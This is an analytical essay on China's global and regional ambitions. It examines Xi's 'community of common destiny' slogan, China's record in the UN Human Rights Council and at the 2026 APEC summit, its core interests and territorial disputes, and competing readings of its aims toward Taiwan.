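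Xi has used the phrase "community of common destiny" far more often. He used it in Moscow in March 2013, at the UN General Assembly in September 2015 and at the UN's Geneva office in January 2017, where he called sovereign equality the most important norm between states. The Party wrote the phrase into its constitution in October 2017, and the legislature added it to the preamble of the state constitution in March 2018. The State Council denied in a September 2023 white paper that the idea meant replacing one system or civilisation with another.

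Around 2015, official translators began to replace "common destiny" with "shared future", though the Chinese wording has hardly changed. The older English is closer, because *mingyun* means destiny or fate. Tsang, in *Lo que Xi realmente quiere de Trump*, calls the newer version a mistranslation, and often a deliberate one. "Shared future" does sound more voluntary, since people can choose a future but not a destiny. But *mingyun* is also an everyday word, and Xi tends to explain the idea with the image of people in the same boat. In November 2026 he compared Asia-Pacific countries to "passengers riding the same ship", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), an image that, like the word *mingyun*, leaves open who would lead.

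Other governments notice the difference. When Vietnam agreed in December 2023 to build such a community with China, the Chinese text used *mingyun*, while the Vietnamese text referred to a shared future.

### The four global initiatives

Since 2021 Xi has added four "global initiatives". In *Column*, a commentary published by Xinhua, Mwangi (2026) describes them as strategic guidance for building the "community of common destiny".

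| Initiative | What Beijing offers | What it asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Development (September 2021) | Funds and projects to speed up the UN's 2030 development goals | Put development at the centre of international cooperation |
| Security (April 2022) | Dialogue and mediation | Respect sovereignty, take others' "legitimate security concerns" seriously and give up "bloc politics" |
| Civilization (March 2023) | Cultural and educational exchanges | Do not impose one's own interpretation of values such as democracy |
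| Governance (September 2025) | Support for the UN and a larger say for developing countries | Treat states as equals and oppose domination by a few of them |

A poor country would give up almost nothing by agreeing to these requests, but the United States would give up a great deal because it relies on alliances, sanctions and public criticism of other governments. Beijing says that more than 130 countries and international organisations support the development initiative, but because joining requires so little of them, their support is weak evidence that they accept Chinese leadership. Beijing also claims to have mobilised over $23 billion for more than 1,800 projects by June 2026. The Tribune thinks readers should treat these figures with caution. Even taken at face value, they average about $13 million a project.

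The security initiative is the most contentious. Xi announced it two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Moscow had justified its demands on NATO with very similar language about the security concerns of others. When the principles conflict, Beijing decides which one matters more. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, points out that Beijing professes respect for national sovereignty but has not condemned the invasion.

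### Slogan, shield or design for leadership

Chinese diplomats work hard to get the phrase "community of common destiny" into joint statements and UN resolutions, which suggests that it matters to Beijing. There are also reasons to dismiss China's proposals as slogans, since few governments would object in public to peace, prosperity or mutual respect, and Chinese officials have good career reasons to repeat whatever Xi says. The Tribune calls the governance initiative nebulous, and infers that the four initiatives had no overarching strategy because Xi introduced them one at a time. But a vague phrase can still be useful as a sign of deference, because other governments can sign it without promising anything specific.

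The phrase may also be a defence of sovereignty that shields autocracies from criticism, which is close to Weiss's account of a Party trying to make the world safe for itself. Xi's Geneva speech and the civilization initiative's warning against imposing values both support this reading. Yu Jie of Chatham House, a British think tank, takes a fairly benign view of the same material in Observator News' *Planul lui Xi Jinping pentru o nouă ordine mondială*, a Romanian account of the Financial Times report. She thinks the governance initiative would keep the UN at the centre while giving more influence to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. She does not think China is becoming an American-style hegemon.

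Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research in the United States sees a larger ambition. In *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020), she concludes from official and scholarly Chinese writing that Beijing wants a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony". It would be partial because it would cover much of the Global South instead of the whole world, loose because Beijing would not govern other countries directly, and malleable because membership would not depend on geography, culture or ideology. Doshi's "partial hegemony" is a similar idea.

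Beijing's work in Brics, a group of large developing economies, and in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation gives her account some support. Prospect's *On the world stage, Xi projects confidence* describes both groups as part of China's claim to lead the "majority world", which is backed by a development bank that has approved billions of dollars in projects. But Brics members have no common foreign policy. Their foreign ministers failed to agree a joint statement in May 2026, and in September their leaders agreed only on a bland appeal for peace in the Middle East, shortly after Iran had attacked a fellow member, the United Arab Emirates. If Beijing has a hegemony here, it is a loose one, because Beijing either could not stop two members from fighting or did not try.

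Liza Tobin, a former US government analyst (not the Daniel Tobin who wrote about Xi's Marxism), sees a design for global leadership in China's proposals. In a 2018 article, *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance*, she argued that if Xi succeeded, a network of partnerships centred on China would replace America's alliances, and other countries would regard the Party's way of governing as superior to electoral democracy. The Party's preference for what the *People's Daily* has called "partnership rather than alliances" fits her argument. So does Xi's 2024 statement, quoted in The Tribune, that China should play "an active and leading role" in reforming global economic governance. In the same Tribune article, Charles Parton, a British China specialist, says the four initiatives rest on an ambition to replace the United States as "the dominant world power and arbiter of values".

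In his September 2026 version, Tsang explains how China could get there. He still ranks Party rule first among Xi's aims, with China's standing in the world close behind. Xi calls the present order undemocratic because Western countries make up a minority of the UN's members and of the world's population. He proposes to "democratise" international relations, which Tsang takes to mean making the UN and similar bodies answer to the Global South. Xi insists that China belongs to the Global South and expects China to lead it, so the resulting order would centre on China. Tsang describes a "double pivot" that consists of winning over the Global South and taking Taiwan.

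Beijing keeps its Security Council veto and has long opposed a permanent seat for Japan, which suggests that it would not accept majority rule for itself. This supports Tsang's argument that "democratisation" is a means to influence, but a majority of poor countries would not necessarily do what China wants. Tsang also writes, in Perfil's *¿Era inevitable Xi Jinping?*, that China wants global pre-eminence on its own terms and does not aspire to take on the burdens of American primacy. Enforcing rules worldwide is one of the largest of those burdens, and China would fall short of global hegemony if it refused to do this.

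Perhaps the boldest recent language comes from a study meeting at China's foreign ministry after the Central Committee's October 2026 plenum. According to Observator News, participants resolved to present Xi as a world-class leader and to get the international community to look east and learn from both China and the Party. This supports Liza Tobin's argument because these officials would carry out such a plan, although they were also flattering Xi.

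### What China does in the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council in Geneva is a good place to test these interpretations because China has tried to add to the rules, block criticism and influence appointments there. The General Assembly elects the Council's 47 members, who vote by majority. They can order investigations but cannot force a government to obey.

China has had some success in getting its language into Human Rights Council resolutions. In June 2017 the Council passed a Chinese resolution on how development contributes to human rights by 30 votes to 13, with 3 abstentions. In March 2018 it passed another, on "mutually beneficial cooperation", which included Xi's phrase about a shared future. That text favoured dialogue and technical help for governments and offered little to victims of their abuses. It passed by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions, and only the United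 States voted against it.

Washington left the Council three months later. Even with the United States gone, China's next resolution on the subject, in June 2020, passed by only 23 to 16, with 8 abstentions, because European and other democracies that had abstained in 2018 now voted no. A third resolution passed in 2021 by 26 to 15. None of these resolutions repealed an existing human rights treaty or ended the Council's power to investigate abuses.

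China has been most successful at blocking action in the UN Human Rights Council when China itself was the target. On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States and several allies then asked the Council only to debate the report. They lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions, and Muslim-majority states including Indonesia, Pakistan and Senegal voted with China.

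Seven weeks later the Council met to discuss Iran's violent suppression of protests. China proposed deleting the paragraph that created an investigation. The proposal failed, and the Council set up the investigation by 25 votes to 6, with 16 abstentions. Many of the governments that had helped China avoid a debate did not protect Iran, a country friendly to China, from an investigation.

Both votes fit well with the view that China is defending sovereignty, since it opposed outside scrutiny each time. The Xinjiang vote also gives Rolland some support, because governments across the Global South deferred to Beijing on a subject it cares about deeply. But China lost the Iran vote, where its own record was not at stake, and a state that led the Council would be able to win such votes.

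Appointments matter less here. In 2020 a Chinese diplomat joined the five-member group that recommends candidates for the Council's independent expert posts, but the group does not make the final choice. Elsewhere in the UN, Chinese nationals headed four of the fifteen specialised agencies in 2020 but only one, the Food and Agriculture Organization, by 2023. This quick drop suggests that China was not trying to take over the UN by staffing it, though it may also reflect other governments' hard campaigning against Chinese candidates.

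### The Shenzhen summit

In November 2026 Xi hosted the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States, Japan and Russia. Its members adopt non-binding texts by consensus.

China Daily (2025) reported that officials from the member economies had approved China's theme for the 2026 APEC summit, "Building an Asia-Pacific Community to Prosper Together", a year in advance. In another article that month, China Daily linked the summit to "the Asia-Pacific community with a shared future". The leaders left "shared future" out of the title of their agreed text. The Chinese version, which the *People's Daily* website published as *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (人民网, 2026), has the word for "community" but not the word for "destiny". All the members, including the United States under Trump, had already accepted "Asia-Pacific community" as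 a goal in 2020. Beijing therefore got a phrase that APEC already used and that Chinese readers could associate with Xi.

China got less on substance. In December 2025 it had listed reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO) among its priorities, according to the National Center for APEC, an American business association. Jiji Press reported in *(Update) APEC Leaders Omit WTO Role in Declaration for 2nd Straight Year* that the leaders' declaration did not mention the WTO, for the second year in a row. APEC (2026) announced in August that China had also proposed outcomes on several other subjects, including artificial intelligence. On AI, the leaders only praised the forum's efforts to advance discussion, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026).

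*Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes* (The Standard, 2026) reports that foreign minister Wang Yi nevertheless presented the text as the most consequential achievement in APEC's history. *Shenzhen APEC* (Singh, 2026) notes that China counted 50 outcomes from its year as chair, but calls the summit a hosting success and not a breakthrough. The thin text shows that even the host can impose little when every member has a veto, but it is much weaker evidence of what China would do without that limit.

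How Beijing ran the event may be more revealing. It dropped the informal sessions where leaders usually talk freely, and diplomats complained to the Financial Times that the programme seemed designed to limit open discussion. Security for Trump and Vladimir Putin could partly explain this.

Trump and Putin also joined Xi for the first formal meeting of the leaders of China, the United States and Russia, where they discussed Ukraine, the Middle East and the Korean peninsula. In CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy*, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said this gave "the flavour of the three powers deciding for others". That is hard to reconcile with an initiative that opposes domination by a few countries. The three also declared that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not "abuse their jurisdiction". This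 fits China's dislike of outside judgement, but Putin is wanted by the court and Trump has imposed sanctions on it, so Beijing may not have needed to push for the statement.

Doshi wrote that for most people the image of the meeting suggested a world that "increasingly revolves around Beijing's power and preferences", according to ABC News' *Xi projects China's global influence after hosting Trump and Putin at APEC* (2026). Hoo Tiang Boon of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore read it as a display of China's great-power status, which sets it apart from other countries. Hoo's reading requires a smaller ambition than Doshi's, since Xi was meeting the leaders of two other great powers.

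Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, takes a middle position in the Financial Times report. He thinks China is determined to become the leading power in Asia and one of the leading powers in the world, expects its core interests to take priority, and wants to strip the international order of its liberal content. Regional primacy with a large share of influence elsewhere seems to fit the record in Geneva and Shenzhen better than reading the "community of common destiny" as either an empty slogan or a plan to command the world. Hass leaves open whether China can achieve even this. Analysts in the same report say Beijing is so far unwilling to send its forces far beyond its region or to spend on international security as the United States has, which is some evidence that it does not seek global hegemony.

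## Core interests and the record in territorial disputes

Hass expects Beijing to want priority for its core interests, the matters on which it officially says it will not bargain. What this would require of other countries depends on which matters Beijing lists and whether it adds more as China grows stronger. China's territorial record is stronger evidence of its priorities than the list, because over decades it has both given up land and fought over it, and both involve real losses.

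### The formula

*China's "Core Interests" and the East China Sea* (Campbell, Meick and colleagues, 2013) traces the term "core interests" in public diplomacy to January 2003, when China's foreign minister told the US secretary of state that Taiwan concerned China's core interests. The term had no authoritative definition until July 2009, when State Councillor Dai Bingguo, closing a round of talks with the United States, ranked China's "basic systems" and national security first, sovereignty and territorial integrity second, and sustained economic and social development third. In September 2011, a government white paper listed six core interests without ranking them.

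| Item in the 2011 white paper | Dai's rank for it in 2009 | Does it have a border? |
|---|---|---|
| State sovereignty | Second | Partly, since it covers land but also freedom from outside interference |
| National security | First | No |
| Territorial integrity | Second | Yes |
| National reunification | Not listed separately | Yes (Taiwan) |
| The constitutional political system and social stability | First, as "basic systems" | No |
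| Basic safeguards for sustainable development | Third | No |

The English-language China Daily (2009) called the three items on Dai's list "major concerns", a milder term than the "core interests" he ranks in the Chinese report that China Digital Times translated.

Other governments can see roughly where the limits of the geographic core interests lie, and can respect China's territorial integrity by leaving its land alone. The other core interests have no such clear limits. Beijing could treat a foreign radio broadcast as an attack on its political system, or a ban on chip sales as an attack on its development.

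Dai put non-territorial interests first. In a December 2010 article on the foreign ministry's website, he again began with the political system and included the Party's leadership in it, according to Beijing Review (2013). He called this his personal understanding, but few officials were better placed to know. His ranking supports the regime-security reading. The white paper supports it less, because it lists state sovereignty first, but it was written mostly for foreigners.

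Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law lists national security interests that largely match the white paper's core interests. The list begins with the state's power to govern, followed by sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustained development, and "other major State interests", which could mean almost anything. Article 32, as translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), also makes the state responsible for protecting Chinese activities and assets in outer space, on the international seabed and in the polar regions. This extends the government's duties far beyond Asia but does not claim territory in any of these areas.

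### Whether the list has grown

At first Chinese officials named only Taiwan as a core interest. They added Tibet and Xinjiang in 2006, according to Campbell and colleagues. Beijing had governed both regions for more than half a century, so it was applying a new term to a position it already held.

It is less clear whether China considers the South China Sea a core interest. In April 2010 the New York Times reported that Chinese officials had privately told American officials that it now was. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, later said that Dai had told her the same thing. Campbell and colleagues found no public record of Dai's remark, though many analysts came to treat the sea's core-interest status as settled fact. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied the reports. Confirming them would have alarmed China's neighbours, but denying them might have looked weak at home.

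In April 2013 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the Senkakus, uninhabited islands that Japan governs and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japanese media reported that the spokeswoman called the issue "of course" a core interest, but in the transcript the ministry later published, the issue only "touches on" core interests. Either she misspoke or someone decided that she had gone too far. The ministry could have left her answer unchanged if Beijing had wanted to raise the islands' status.

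More recent statements do not clearly add maritime claims to the list of core interests either. When Xi met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, he named four "red lines", of which only Taiwan is a territory. The others were democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development.

*Qiushi* praised the 2011 white paper as a clear declaration, according to Chinascope's *What Does China Tell the World in Its Peaceful Development White Paper?* Chinese scholars have found it much less clear. In *Securing China's core interests*, Zeng, Xiao and Breslin (2015) coded 108 Chinese articles on core interests from 2008 to 2013 and concluded that the boundary between core and non-core interests was "movable and porous". They also report that government agencies have an incentive to call their own work a core interest because the label may bring in money. A new "core interest"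 is therefore not always a sign of foreign ambition. People in the forestry sector, for example, used the label for a programme that turns farmland back into forest.

A more worrying argument came in the summer of 2010 from Han Xudong, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, who wrote that as China grew stronger it could "publicize by installments" the core interests it was able to protect. Jamestown Foundation's *Hawks vs. Doves* contrasts this with the view of Da Wei, a researcher at a state think tank, who wanted a minimal definition and feared that China would expand the definition arbitrarily as its power rose. Neither man spoke for the leadership. But if leaders thought like Han, a short list of core interests would show only how much they could currently defend.

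### Twenty-three disputes

M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) that the People's Republic had been involved in 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and had offered to compromise in 17 of them.

| Type of dispute | Number | Beijing offered a compromise | Settled by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
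| Homeland (Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Land frontier | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 17 |

The two totals of 17 match by coincidence, as they do not cover exactly the same disputes. Britain and Portugal agreed to return Hong Kong and Macao without any territorial concession from China, while China made offers to India and Bhutan but never reached a settlement with either.

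China often accepted less than half of the contested land. It received 6% on the border with Nepal, 18% with Burma, 29% with Mongolia and nothing with Afghanistan. With Pakistan it received 60% but handed over some other land. Fravel's figures for twelve of the settled land disputes add up to roughly 73,500 square kilometres, of which China received about a fifth. The unsettled border dispute with India involves about 125,000 square kilometres, more than all twelve combined.

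Tajikistan made the best bargain, at least on paper. China claimed about 28,000 square kilometres of the Pamir mountains, roughly a fifth of the country. Under an agreement of 2002 it received 1,000, slightly less than the area of Hong Kong:

1,000 ÷ 28,000 = 3.6%

An earlier agreement had divided another sector evenly. If that sector was the remaining 430 square kilometres in dispute, China received another 215 square kilometres, which brought its share of the total disputed area to about 4.3%.

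Such percentages depend on how much China originally claimed. Beijing gave up about 96% of its claim to the Pamirs but still gained land from a much weaker neighbour that had just been through a civil war. China had pressed the claim since the late nineteenth century, so Beijing did not invent it as a bargaining trick. But Fravel's interviews suggest that before the Soviet collapse Beijing had considered dropping the claim in exchange for a single island on the Russian border, so it probably did not value the mountains very highly.

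Beijing also accepted the general lines of the "unequal treaties", under which the Qing dynasty had ceded almost 2 million square kilometres to foreign powers. Hong Kong and Macao were the only exceptions. In 1964, when Chinese and Soviet negotiators had already agreed on how to divide most of the river islands in the east, Mao told visiting Japanese communists that China had yet to settle its account for land lost to the tsars. He soon claimed that he had been "firing empty cannons", but Soviet leaders believed the threat. In 1991, the two countries signed an agreement almost identical to the one negotiated in 1964.

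### Trading land for help against unrest

Fravel found that Chinese leaders usually made concessions when they faced serious trouble at home. China's ethnic minorities live mostly along its land borders, where the state was weak for decades. A neighbour could shelter rebels or refuse to, so Beijing sometimes valued its cooperation more than the disputed land.

Tibet is the clearest example. Beijing had turned down Nepal's request for border talks in 1956, and its talks with Burma had stalled in 1957. The Tibetan revolt reached its height in 1959, with perhaps more than 50,000 rebels. That September, Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to Burma's leader to reopen talks, and the following January China's top leaders agreed to seek settlements by "give and take". Burma got many of the terms that Beijing had refused three years earlier. Nepal let Chinese troops pursue Tibetan rebels on its territory. In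 April 1960, Zhou also offered to accept India's position in the east if China kept the Aksai Chin plateau in the west, but the talks failed.

In 1962, while China was recovering from a famine that had killed tens of millions, more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang to the Soviet Union across a border guarded by only 110 Chinese frontier soldiers. Beijing then compromised with North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. It made further concessions after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and again when separatist violence broke out in Xinjiang in the 1990s. These peaceful settlements also harmed some people, because in return Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers.

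Fravel argues against the alternative explanation that Beijing wanted allies against Moscow, because its first offers came before the open break with the Soviet Union, and in 1964 it was negotiating seriously with Moscow too. His own theory does not explain every concession. Mao gave an island to North Vietnam in 1957 to help it against the United States, and in 2004, when China faced no particular crisis at home, it divided two strategic river islands with Russia.

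Fravel's account is good evidence for the regime-security reading, since China's leaders repeatedly gave up land to protect their rule. But it is less reassuring about the future, because a government in firm control of its frontiers has less need of its neighbours' help. Fravel expected this to make concessions to India and Bhutan less likely. China has almost never compromised over islands, which are too remote to affect unrest at home and easy to keep claiming.

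### Pressure at sea

Fravel counts disputes over land and islands but leaves out those over exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast in which a state has rights to the fish, oil and gas. Much of the conflict in the South China Sea is about such waters, so one can accept his count and still find China's recent conduct at sea alarming. Fravel (2015) himself wrote in *Things Fall Apart* that China's assertion of its maritime claims had begun to undo years of successful diplomacy with its neighbours.

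In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs about 120 nautical miles west of Luzon. Chinese patrol ships blocked it, and during the standoff Beijing held up imports of Philippine bananas. The Philippine ships left in June because Manila believed both sides had agreed to withdraw. China kept ships there and has controlled access to the shoal since.

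From late 2013, Chinese dredgers turned seven reefs in the Spratly Islands into about 13 square kilometres of artificial land, and China built three long runways on it. Fravel puts the natural area of the entire Spratly group at about 5 square kilometres. Xi said in Washington in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands, but US officials say it later put missiles on them. Kang and colleagues say, in a remark reprinted by Pekingnology, that every country in the region is reclaiming land and militarising islets. Vietnam has built on a large scale in recent years, but it has no coast guard comparable to China's, which uses the new harbours to stay for long periods off other countries' coasts.

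The Philippines took China to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In July 2016 the tribunal in The Hague found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. It did not decide who owns the islands. China, which had refused to take part, called the award null and void.

China and the Philippines have not settled any of their territorial disputes since. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard personnel carrying knives and axes attacked Philippine boats at Second Thomas Shoal, where a few Philippine marines live on a rusting ship that Manila ran aground in 1999. A month later the two governments made a temporary arrangement that let Manila supply the marines. In August 2025 two Chinese vessels collided with each other near Scarborough Shoal while chasing a Philippine ship, and in September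 Beijing declared part of the shoal a nature reserve. The Philippines, which chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2026, made a code of conduct for the South China Sea one of its goals for the year. Such a code would govern behaviour but would not decide who owns the reefs.

### The Japanese and Indian disputes

In the East China Sea, Beijing stepped up its patrols after Japan's government bought three of the Senkaku Islands from a private owner in 2012. Japan counted Chinese government ships near the islands on 355 days in 2024. In November 2025 Chinese coast guard ships sailed through the islands' territorial waters during a quarrel over the Japanese prime minister's comments on Taiwan. Japan still governed the islands at the start of 2026. Fravel points out that a 1960 treaty obliges the United States to help defend territory under Japanese administration, which probably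 explains much of China's caution about landing there.

The dispute with India has been deadlier. In June 2020 troops fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley in the Himalayas, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died, the first deaths in fighting on the border since 1975. In October 2024 the two governments agreed on patrols at the last places where their troops had blocked each other, and in August 2025 they agreed to set up a group of experts to look for parts of the border they could settle early. Relations had improved a lot by the start of 2026, but both armies still kept large forces near the border, and the governments had not agreed where it runs.

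### When Beijing coerces

Ketian Zhang, a political scientist at George Mason University, tries to explain these choices in her book *China's Gambit*. She argues that Beijing weighs the need to show resolve against the economic cost of coercion, and tends to coerce when the need is high and the cost is low. If both are high, it coerces only over the issues it cares about most. In her account, Beijing prefers trade restrictions and the coast guard to the navy when there is a high risk that other countries will unite against China.

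China's conduct in the South China Sea fits this fairly well. American forces left their Philippine bases in 1992, which lowered the risk of a strong response, and by early 1995 China had used naval ships to occupy Mischief Reef. It was more restrained in the early 2000s, when it wanted trade agreements with South-East Asia. By 2012 China's neighbours depended more on its market than it did on theirs, but Washington was paying closer attention to Asia. In the dispute over Scarborough Shoal that year, Beijing sent patrol ships and restricted imports of Philippine bananas.

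Showing resolve matters to China because it has several rivals at sea, and punishing one may discourage the others. China has usually been harder on the Philippines than on Malaysia, which also drills for gas in waters China claims but does so quietly. Zhang, in *Response to Dylan M.H. Loh’s Review of China’s Gambit*, argues that nationalism cannot explain the difference. Popular feeling changes slowly, while Beijing's use of pressure can change within a year or two and differs between countries with similar claims.

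Zhang accepts that lower-level officials do not always carry out decisions rationally. Local governments sometimes weaken sanctions that Beijing has ordered, and Beijing heavily punished some local actors who "went rogue" in the East China Sea. This makes the Galwan clash hard to interpret. The clash did China little good and pushed India closer to the United States, but outsiders do not know whether Beijing ordered it or local commanders lost control.

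Zhang's theory explains when and how Beijing pursues its claims, and it would apply equally to a government seeking security or one seeking regional primacy. It does imply that China's restraint depends partly on consequences that other countries can make more or less severe.

### Old claims, harder enforcement

China's territorial claims have grown very little, but it now enforces them far more. Fravel found that Beijing had made all its claims to homeland areas and offshore islands between 1949 and 1951, except its claim to the Senkakus. It claimed those in 1971, after a survey suggested that there might be oil nearby. Growing power cannot explain that claim, because China was still weak. In 2020, Fravel wrote in *Mike Pompeo criticized China for not respecting its neighbors’ territorial integrity* (MIT Center for International Studies) that China had not reopened any border it had settled.

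At least one case may be an exception. In June 2020 China objected to international funding for a wildlife sanctuary in eastern Bhutan, saying the area was disputed. Bhutan rejected the claim, and the sanctuary had not come up in earlier border talks. Beijing answered that the eastern part of the border had long been in dispute. If the claim was new, it is a small piece of evidence against the regime-security reading, since it concerns one nature reserve on a border the two countries never agreed on.

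At sea, Beijing can demand more without moving the line on its map, because it has never explained exactly what rights it claims inside the line. A 2021 law lets its coast guard use weapons against foreign vessels in waters under China's "jurisdiction", and 2024 rules let it detain foreigners for up to 60 days. Critics of Kang and colleagues are therefore right that a study of fixed goals misses something. The exchange by Doshi and colleagues includes a letter criticising the original article for seriously overlooking China's clashes with its neighbours.

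Fixed claims count against the theory that a state's territorial ambitions grow with its power. The best evidence is from Central Asia. When the Soviet Union collapsed, China had disputes over more than 34,000 square kilometres with three new and very weak states, and it took only a small share. If Beijing had been following Han's advice about instalments, this would have been a good time to announce one. It had the means to push harder, although it also needed those states' help in Xinjiang.

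The record in territorial disputes is much weaker evidence of whether the party seeks global hegemony, because a state can set the world's rules without taking other countries' land. The United States became the leading power in East Asia without annexing Japan or South Korea.

Fixed claims do not rule out regional primacy either. If China fully enforced its existing claims in the South China Sea, it could decide who fishes, drills and sails warships in most of that sea, which carries much of the world's trade. Leaders who feared nationalist anger would have reason to maintain these claims, but they could do that with speeches and a few patrols. The runways and missiles fit the goal of regional primacy better, because they help keep the US Navy away. An essay in China-US Focus argues that armed conflict over the islands would bring China's pursuit of sovereignty into conflict with its political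 system and development, which are also core interests. Beijing's conduct at sea has so far been consistent with that view, as it has pressed its neighbours hard but stopped short of war.

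## Taiwan as a final claim or a first step

Taiwan is the only place over which Beijing has written a threat of war into law. About 23 million people live there under a government they elect, and the People's Republic has never ruled them. China's leaders plainly want the island, but analysts disagree over whether getting it would complete their territorial aims or help them pursue larger ones.

### How Beijing's claim took shape

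The Qing dynasty conquered Taiwan in 1683 and lost it to Japan in 1895 after a war. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the Nationalist government of the Republic of China took over the island. In 1949 that government lost the civil war to the Communists and fled to Taiwan, where it went on claiming to rule all of China. Mao was preparing to invade when the Korean War broke out in June 1950 and President Harry Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait.

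For much of the next three decades Beijing promised to "liberate" Taiwan and shelled small Nationalist-held islands near the mainland coast. On 1 January 1979, the day Washington recognised the People's Republic, Beijing ended the shelling and appealed for peaceful reunification, but it has never renounced force. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 calls for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if a major event occurs that would lead to its secession, or if no possibility of peaceful reunification remains. Beijing alone would decide whether the last condition had been met, so the law restrains it very little.

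In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi called complete reunification with Taiwan a natural requirement of national rejuvenation, his wider programme. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) notes in its Annual Threat Assessment that Beijing publicly insists it cannot achieve rejuvenation by 2049 without Taiwan. Taken literally, this makes 2049 a deadline for reunification, though Xi has not said what he would do if China missed it.

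Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, holds that the Republic of China and the People's Republic are not subordinate to each other and that only Taiwan's people can decide its future. He considers the island already independent, so he sees no need to declare it. In long-running surveys by National Chengchi University, most people prefer some version of the present arrangement, and fewer than one in ten want unification, now or later. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it opposes any attempt to take the island by force and has a legal commitment to supply it with weapons.

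On 29 December 2025 the PLA began an exercise around Taiwan called "Justice Mission 2025". Erickson (2025), a professor at the US Naval War College, wrote that day in *The Pentagon's New China Report* that combat patrols were under way and that China had marked out sea and air zones for live fire the next day. He thought the exercise might rehearse key parts of a blockade. Leaders would want such practice whether they were planning a war or hoping to frighten Taipei out of declaring independence.

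### The case that Taiwan would be enough

On the bounded reading, Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons that apply nowhere else. In *Target Taiwan*, written for Defense Priorities, Goldstein (2025) argues that China treats Taiwan differently from its neighbours because it does not consider Taiwan one of them. Taiwan's official language is Mandarin, and a museum in Taipei holds many of the most revered objects of Chinese civilisation, which the Nationalists brought with them when they fled. Japan and the Philippines have never been part of China in any meaningful way, and Beijing claims only islets and reefs from them. If China's leaders took Taiwan because they thought it was Chinese, that reason would not apply to Luzon, the main island of the Philippines.

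The Party's leaders also fear losing power if Taiwan breaks away. Even a leadership with no interest in dominating Asia would therefore want to control the island, and would be safer once it did.

The Party has not always claimed Taiwan. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that he would support Taiwan's struggle for independence from Japan, as he would Korea's. The Party began demanding the island's return during the Second World War. It has kept that demand for about eighty years, and China was far too weak to act on it for much of that time, so China's growing power did not create the demand.

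Some of Goldstein's other evidence is weaker. He calls China's record on the use of force over the last fifty years remarkably peaceful, but China invaded Vietnam in 1979. The invasion does not clearly refute him, because China withdrew within about a month and kept almost none of the land. He also takes defence budgets of around 1% of output as evidence that Tokyo and Manila have historically felt little threat from China. Japan has since raised its defence spending to about 2% of output, largely because of China.

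Reunification with Taiwan might not satisfy the Party for long. The Party has taught it as the national cause for three generations. After achieving it, the Party might spend its energy on governing the island or look for another cause. Nobody, perhaps including Xi, can know in advance which it would do.

The bounded reading matters for American policy. Swaine (2025) argues that Taiwan is an important but not vital American interest, and that China would be less likely to attack if Washington ruled out defending the island militarily. This could be true if Beijing mainly fears losing Taiwan for good and sees American support as the cause. But if Beijing is mainly waiting for a good opportunity to attack, ruling out a military defense would provide it.

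### Colby's sequence

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who wrote of China looking "farther afield", sees Taiwan as a first step. In *America Can Defend Taiwan* (2021), he wrote that keeping the island out of Beijing's control was crucial to denying China regional hegemony and "eventually global pre-eminence".

Colby and Jakub Grygiel, a fellow strategist, set out how this would work in *Realizing the Contact & Blunt Layers in Europe and Asia* (2021), a study for the US Defense Department. They argue that China is not strong enough to defeat the United States and all its Asian partners at once, but could quickly defeat a vulnerable member of this coalition before the others decided whether to fight. The remaining members would then have more reason to doubt American protection, and some might leave. Beijing could repeat this until the coalition was too weak to resist. Colby and Grygiel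 call this a "focused and sequential strategy".

Taiwan comes first because it is close to China and has no formal alliance with Washington. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Strategy of Denial*, Colby's book *The Strategy of Denial* names the Philippines and Vietnam as the other top targets. Colby and Grygiel expect China to be able to assault Luzon by the early 2030s. China could also attack Vietnam across their land border, as it did in 1979, but with a far better army. Beijing might only want Manila to end its alliance with Washington, or Hanoi to refuse one, which would not require annexing either country.

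The argument has a military side, based on the geography of the First Island Chain. To reach the open Pacific, Chinese ships must pass through straits between islands that the United States or its partners hold. Taiwan is in the middle of the chain, and deep water begins close to its eastern shore. American planners have long called Taiwan a cork in a bottle, meaning that whoever holds the island can keep China's navy in or let it out.

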